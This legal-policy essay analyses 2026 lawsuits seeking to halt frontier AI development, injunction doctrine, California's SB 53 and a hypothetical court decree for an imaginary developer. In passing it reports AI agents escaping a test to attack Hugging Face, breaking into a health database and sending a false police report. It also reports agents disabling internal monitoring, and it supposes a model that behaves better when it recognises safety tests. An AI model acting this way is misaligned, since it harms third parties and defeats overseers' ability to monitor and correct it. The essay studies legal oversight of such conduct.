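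On September 28, after the attack on Hugging Face, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that went much further. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It would also restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. OpenAI can object that a temporary injunction normally protects the relief the complaint seeks, and that this complaint was about a chatbot's users. Florida could respond by amending the complaint.

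Florida argues in its motion that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such an order: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. The leaders' statements help Florida show danger, because a company that has warned about its own technology can't easily call the risk imaginary. But wanting rules for everyone is different from consenting to an injunction against one company. Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesperson, made this point when he said the company supports policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

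OpenAI had also paused training on its most capable models and said it would resume only once it had more safeguards and "alignment improvements" in place. The pause weakens Florida's claim that the court must act immediately. But courts are wary of defendants who stop voluntarily, because they can start again. OpenAI's condition for resuming is about as vague as Florida's, and OpenAI alone decides when it has been met. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

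### What would OpenAI have to stop?

A judge who granted Florida's request would have to define nearly every important word in it:

| Term | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A model trained from scratch. OpenAI could keep retraining an old model until it was much stronger | Any model whose weights have changed. OpenAI could not retrain a model to fix a dangerous flaw |
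| Develop | Run a large training run. OpenAI could still make a finished model more capable with better tools | Do any research that might improve a model, including much safety research |
| Guardrails | Filters on what users can ask for. These would not have stopped agents that escaped from a test | Proof that the model won't cause serious harm, which nobody can supply |

One solution is to define the ban by computing power. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations, and a judge could forbid any training run above a similar limit. An engineer could check compliance from records of how OpenAI used its chips. But developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computing power, so a model below the limit would eventually be as capable as the ones the judge meant to stop.

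The word "independent" is just as hard to interpret. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the request as a ban on developing models without "third-party guardrails", while Claims Journal describes it as a ban on developing them without outside oversight. If outsiders must build the guardrails, OpenAI would have to give them access to its most valuable technology. If they only have to approve OpenAI's own guardrails, somebody must choose the outsiders and set the standard they apply.

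An outsider with the power to end a halt would also have more influence than an ordinary monitor. She would be blamed if she approved a model that later caused a disaster, but few people would notice if she blocked one that would have been harmless. She would therefore have a reason to keep refusing, and OpenAI would ask the judge to review each refusal, which is the kind of supervision the halt was supposed to avoid.

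### Eight more states

On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states use the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints. The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Most of the examples involve ChatGPT's users, such as people whose delusions it encouraged, but the complaints also cite rogue agents, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of them.

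The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Pusateri cited parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users in response, but these don't address the proposed restriction on self-improving models.

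It is unclear what would count as self-improving. A model that rewrites itself without human help clearly would, but a model that writes code for its successor might not if engineers then review that code. "Aligned with human values" is almost as broad as "benefits all of humanity". The cases are in eight courts, and Florida's is in a ninth, so OpenAI could also face several definitions at once.

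New York's highest court refused a similar condition in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970). It agreed that dust from a cement plant near Albany was a nuisance to the plant's neighbors, and it considered closing the plant unless the company eliminated the dust within 18 months. It awarded the neighbors money instead, because the solution depended on research by the whole industry, which one company could not control. OpenAI could argue that alignment also depends on research by the whole industry. The states could reply that money can compensate neighbors for dust but not the world for losing control of a powerful AI system.

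### Five developers in one suit

The broadest request came from four nonprofits: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. On November 12, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking an order barring the companies from further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

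The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes agents that broke into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Much of the rest consists of the companies' own warnings. The complaint cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If such warnings help plaintiffs win, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them.

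The legal theory is that developing these models creates a public nuisance and is therefore an unlawful business practice. The theory doesn't rely on a benefit mandate, so it works equally well against Google, which has never had one. Standing is also easier to establish. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice, but in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight a practice that threatens its mission.

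### When California judges decline to regulate

The developers may ask the judge to decline the case. Under a doctrine called judicial abstention, California courts can refuse to apply the Unfair Competition Law if doing so would require them to set complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. In *California Grocers Association v. Bank of America* (1994), a trial judge had ordered the bank to lower a $3 fee for deposited checks that bounced. The appeals court reversed the order because it thought the Legislature should decide whether to regulate bank fees.

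A judge would not have to calculate a fair price to ban AI development, but whether society should give up more powerful AI is a far larger policy question than what a bank may charge for a bounced check.

The nonprofits have some good replies. Abstention makes most sense when a regulator can handle the problem, and no agency licenses the development of AI models. Judges also have discretion over whether to abstain. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), a California appeals court allowed a suit over an insurer's refusal to cover therapy for autism, because interpreting a contract and a statute is ordinary work for a judge. California judges also take on large nuisance cases. In 2017 another appeals court in the state largely upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses.

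These replies help Bonta more than they help the nonprofits. He wants OpenAI to stop specific unlawful practices, and a judge can order that while leaving the future of AI to the Legislature. In SB 53, the Legislature already chose to require developers to publish safety policies and report incidents, but not to ban development. A judge who imposed a ban would go well beyond that choice.

### Winning a halt before trial

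The test for a preliminary injunction, which Florida calls a temporary injunction, differs by court:

| Court | What the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|
| Federal courts | That she is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor her |
| California state courts | That the order is justified by her chance of winning and by the harm each side would suffer before trial; a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other |
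| Florida state courts | A substantial likelihood of winning, irreparable harm, no adequate remedy in money, and that the order serves the public interest |

The federal test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar near whales. The Court held that a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough, which is a serious obstacle for anyone whose main fear is an unlikely catastrophe. Even if Amodei's 25% is right, it covers the whole future of AI, while a preliminary injunction lasts only until the case ends. The plaintiff would need evidence that a disaster could happen, or become unavoidable, within that time.

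Recent incidents are better evidence because they have already happened. Florida's motion relies on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior by models. But Walker and Lotz point out that most of the cases investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. These cases might justify an order to secure test environments more easily than an order to stop training.

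State officials have an advantage over private plaintiffs. If a California public body is likely to win under a law that provides for injunctions, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, though the defendant can rebut this. Florida courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to protect public safety. The nonprofits would get neither presumption, and in California a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction must also post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If the order halted work at five of the world's richest companies, security for even a small fraction of their losses could bankrupt a charity.

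### Free speech and state borders

OpenAI could also object that a halt violates the First Amendment. Models produce text, and federal appeals courts have treated computer code as a form of speech. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold that it was. A widow whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University has argued in another court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

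The objection is weaker when the order restricts conduct rather than speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York use its nuisance law to close a bookstore where prostitution took place, even though the closure also stopped book sales. By that reasoning, a judge could stop tests that let agents break into other companies' computers. Florida's request about first-person language would be harder to defend, because it would restrict how OpenAI's chatbot may phrase an answer.

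A state court also has to consider how far its order reaches beyond the state. Florida can regulate what OpenAI sells to Floridians, but OpenAI develops its models elsewhere, for customers around the world. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. That law set conditions for selling in California. An order from a Highlands County court that stopped training in another state would go further, and OpenAI could argue that Florida was making policy for the whole country.

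An order limited to one state avoids this problem but accomplishes much less. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident described asking a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii until OpenAI could show that its safety measures were adequate. Even if he had won, OpenAI could have kept training the same models for everyone else. A judge in San Francisco is in a stronger position because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there.

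### The lawsuit against slowing down

Some plaintiffs want courts to slow AI development, but a suit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow it. The suit claims the agreement may have harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and good intentions are a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI developers who agreed to a joint pause for safety could lose the same way. The plaintiff would first have to prove an agreement, though,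 since several companies can slow down at the same time for their own reasons.

A company that pauses alone or under a court order has not made an agreement with its competitors. A developer that wants to slow down but fears its rivals won't might therefore quietly welcome an order against all of them. A settlement would be riskier, because if the five defendants in the nonprofits' suit negotiated a common pause, a subscriber could call it a cartel, and a judge's approval might not fully protect them.

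### What would a halt achieve?

A recent voluntary delay suggests that a short halt at one company achieves very little. On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so the figure is uncertain, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals don't have to wait.

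A court could order a longer halt and apply it to more companies. If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, five of the leading American developers would have to stop, but developers in China would not. The Trump administration has resisted large-scale AI regulation partly because it fears falling behind Chinese developers. The halted companies could also keep collecting chips and ideas, then make up some of the lost time once the order ended.

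A ban on training would also leave existing models in use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had already trained, so the attack could have happened during a training halt. An order against that kind of test would have prevented it with much less disruption.

Halting a developer with a broad benefit mandate can prevent some harm, but it can't make the company share AI's benefits or publish its research. OpenAI could even argue that a long halt would keep it from fulfilling its mission, because its Charter requires it to be at the cutting edge and it would fall behind.

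The strongest argument for a halt may be that it would give the plaintiff bargaining power. A company that can't train its next model has a reason to accept reporting duties and outside tests that no judge could have designed alone. But the company would also be in a hurry, and it might agree to terms that sound strict but are easy to meet.

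## What arrangement would give a court the best chance?

A developer negotiating an end to a halt will want to write as many of the decree's terms as it can. Some legal scholars think the organization under supervision should write much of the decree, even though that sounds like a way to get weak terms. In *Destabilization Rights* (2004), Sabel and Simon call such a decree "experimentalist."

They think a court contributes mainly by unsettling an institution that has persistently failed and that ordinary politics has not corrected. Once a judge finds the institution liable, its managers can't go on as before and have to bargain with the plaintiffs over what to do instead.

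### How an experimentalist decree works

The court sets a broad goal. The organization then writes its own plan for reaching it, usually after negotiating with the plaintiffs, and proposes ways to measure its progress. Outsiders check the results. The parties revise the plan and the measures on a fixed schedule, based on what they have learned. The judge doesn't have to know the best method at the start, which would be a great advantage in an AI case.

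A court couldn't hold the organization in contempt based on the goal alone. An injunction has to be specific, so the order has to include the plan's definite steps. The judge considers the goal when deciding whether to approve the next version of the plan.

The best evidence for this approach comes from child welfare. Kathleen Noonan, Sabel and Simon described two examples in *Legal Accountability in the Service-Based Welfare State* (2009). Alabama settled a suit over foster children in 1991 by agreeing to general principles, such as fitting services to each child's needs. In a sample of cases, reviewers interviewed the child, the family, the caseworker and others, then scored how well the system had served the child and family. Utah adopted a similar review after a more rigid settlement had failed. Both states improved and had left court supervision by the end of 2009, though Alabama's case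 took about 16 years. But these are case studies by supporters of the idea, and nobody has compared experimentalist decrees with ordinary ones in a large sample.

*Courts As Institutional Reformers* (2017) compares these decrees with bankruptcy, where judges have long overseen the restructuring of failing organizations. In an American bankruptcy reorganization, the company usually proposes the first plan, its creditors vote on it, and a judge decides whether to confirm it. Creditors study the plan closely because they will lose money if it is bad. In an AI case, nobody would have the same incentive to study OpenAI's plan on humanity's behalf.

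The organization may also resist the court's supervision. Klein (2008) argues that experimentalist methods can enforce social and economic rights better than the usual tools, even when a government resists. But ten years of monitors' reports on Rikers Island suggest that resistance can continue despite extensive measurement. The most serious objection is that an organization allowed to write its own test will write one it can pass.

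### California's test of the idea

California has tried something similar since January 2026, when a statute, SB 53, began requiring large AI developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

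The first public dispute under SB 53 began within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a high risk for hacking. OpenAI's framework required safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also work alone for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

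OpenAI handled its uncertainty about the model in two opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model was a high risk for hacking, but explained in its safety report that it was being cautious because it couldn't rule this out. It also had no definitive evidence about the model's autonomy, but there it relied on indirect tests and concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary. OpenAI may have been right about the model, but it had written the rule, interpreted it and run the tests used to decide whether it applied.

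The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and ten months later no public finding or penalty seems to have followed. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement also did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone.

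### A one-page decree

A court could correct some of these weaknesses. Suppose that Fenwick, an imaginary developer, is a public benefit corporation under a charity's control, and its mission is to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity. It has released several models before its safety committee saw the test results, and it settles with the state attorney general on these terms:

1. Fenwick must develop AI safely and for the benefit of all of humanity. The judge will use this goal to decide whether to approve Fenwick's plans, but will not hold Fenwick in contempt for violating this paragraph alone.
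2. Within 60 days, Fenwick must file a plan that lists the tests it will run on each model and the results that will delay a release. Once the judge approves the plan, it becomes part of this order. If she rejects it twice, the monitor will write one. If a term is ambiguous, Fenwick must follow the stricter reading until she rules.
3. The safety committee of the charity's board decides on every release, after having the full test results for 30 days. A release means giving a new or updated model to customers or to more than 100 employees. The committee must also approve any test of a model's hacking ability in advance.
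4. Fenwick must keep all test results, written objections from staff, and the committee's votes and reasons in storage that its AI models can't alter. It may not punish anyone for objecting.
5. Fenwick must tell the monitor within 24 hours if an agent reaches a computer it had no permission to use, and within three days if anyone objects in writing to a release. It must give 30 days' notice before changing its published mission. The monitor will publish a report every six months.
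6. Fenwick and the attorney general each nominate three teams, and the judge appoints one as monitor. The monitor may test any model and interview any employee. Fenwick pays each year's budget in advance into an account that the court controls. A second team will repeat a random fifth of the monitor's tests.
7. Fenwick and the monitor have five days to settle a dispute. A special master then has seven days to recommend a ruling, and the judge will rule within 14 days after that. A disputed release waits for her ruling, but no longer than 30 days unless she extends the wait.
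8. Every six months, Fenwick must propose a revised plan that responds to the monitor's report, and it must justify any test that it wants to weaken.
9. This order ends after five years if the monitor's last four reports found full compliance. Otherwise it continues for a year at a time, up to ten years in all.

The rule on ambiguity is meant for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The court-controlled account follows the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them. The storage rule responds to a problem OpenAI reported in October 2026. According to Boone, agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

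The judge's deadline is probably the weakest term, because nobody can punish a judge for missing it. If she is busy with another trial, the release will go ahead after 30 days unless she extends the wait. The attorney general could still ask for emergency relief.

### A release despite an objection

In the decree's third year, an engineer at Fenwick writes to her manager that a new model seems to recognize safety tests and behave better during them. She recommends a delay. Fenwick releases the model three weeks later.

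If her manager never passed the message on, Fenwick has violated the decree. The monitor can find the message in the company's records or hear about it in an interview, and needs no technical knowledge to see that Fenwick missed the three-day deadline. The judge can fine Fenwick. But the monitor may not discover the message until after the release, which may be too late.

The decree makes concealment much easier to catch than bad judgment. If Fenwick reported the objection and the committee read it but approved the release anyway, the outcome depends on the plan. Suppose the plan requires a delay if, in more than 5% of test runs, the model's written reasoning mentions that it is being tested. A special master can check compliance by counting those runs. If the plan contains no such requirement, Fenwick will win the dispute, even if the monitor agrees with the engineer. The monitor can ask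 for a new requirement at the next revision, which could be six months away.

The engineer might also raise her concern only in conversation because she fears for her career, which would leave no written objection to report. The decree protects her from punishment, but she may not trust it. State law would give her little more confidence. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees it protects. Those who qualify can win only an injunction and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025).

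### A quiet change of mission

Fenwick edits its website to change its mission from ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity to ensuring that it benefits "the people who use it".

The monitor's software compares the website with a saved copy and finds the change on Monday. Fenwick gave no notice, so it has violated the decree, and the judge can order it to restore the old wording. The edit would not have changed Fenwick's duties under the decree anyway, because the first paragraph still refers to all of humanity.

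Fenwick could avoid this violation by giving 30 days' notice before making the same change. The decree doesn't forbid the change itself, so the attorney general would have to challenge the new mission under charity law. A stronger decree would require the judge to approve such a change, though a developer would be less likely to sign it.

Fenwick would be even harder to catch if it kept the wording of its mission but changed what it did. It could move half its safety researchers to product teams and start measuring humanity's benefit by its number of subscribers. It would not have to give notice, because the published mission would be the same. The monitor could describe the shift in her report, and the judge could reject the next plan if its only measure was subscribers. But if Fenwick added a few measures of health and education, the judge would probably defer to its choice.

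### Other supervisors

Some of this work may suit other supervisors better than a court. An attorney general can investigate before anyone has proved a violation, and can act fairly quickly. The letter from 15 states, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office, came about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta sued almost four months after the disclosure. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes his office's plans to build expertise by hiring an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

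Under SB 53, developers send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also provides for confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and it exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. The office may therefore learn things that no outsider knows. But it depends on what the companies tell it, and *Trust but Verify* recommends that California make sure the office gets enough information about serious incidents and build up its capacity to evaluate models. Some experts who study these laws go on to work for the state or for developers. Since working on that report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

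The newest supervisors will be the auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of supervision: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

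The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies made an even weaker commitment on the board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

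| Supervisor | Access | Expertise | Speed | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court with a decree like Fenwick's | Whatever the decree guarantees, with contempt for refusal | Comes from the monitor and special master | About a month for a dispute, or days in an emergency | Strong, since the developer can't choose or dismiss the judge |
| Attorney general | Subpoenas, which a company can resist until a judge enforces them | Growing, but small next to a developer's | Weeks to investigate, months to sue | Fairly strong, but depends on voters and the state's priorities |
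| State office under SB 53 | Reports that the developer writes | Still developing | Up to 15 days after the developer discovers most reportable incidents | Strong, but the developer writes the framework |
| Auditor under the accord | Whatever the company allows | Possibly the best of the four | Could be continuous, but has no deadline | Weak, since the company hires the auditor |

### Where a court adds something

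Courts are bad at noticing problems and have little technical skill, so auditors and state officials should do most of the daily checking. A judge becomes useful when the developer refuses to cooperate. An auditor whose client refuses to show her a model can only complain or resign, and Bonta, who says OpenAI obstructed his investigation, needs a court to enforce his subpoenas.

A judge can also settle what a safety rule means. Ten months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, no authority has publicly decided whether OpenAI read its own framework correctly. Under Fenwick's decree, a judge could have ruled in about a month, and the ruling would have applied to the next model too.

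Finally, a company can't leave a decree at will, as the six companies can leave the accord. A judge could therefore strengthen the accord's auditors by ordering a company to keep its auditor for a full term and send the auditor's findings to the court.

Bonta's suit gives California a chance to obtain terms like these. He would probably have to get most of them in a settlement, which can go further than an order after a trial. OpenAI, which already objects to being singled out, would probably resist a decree that bound no other developer.
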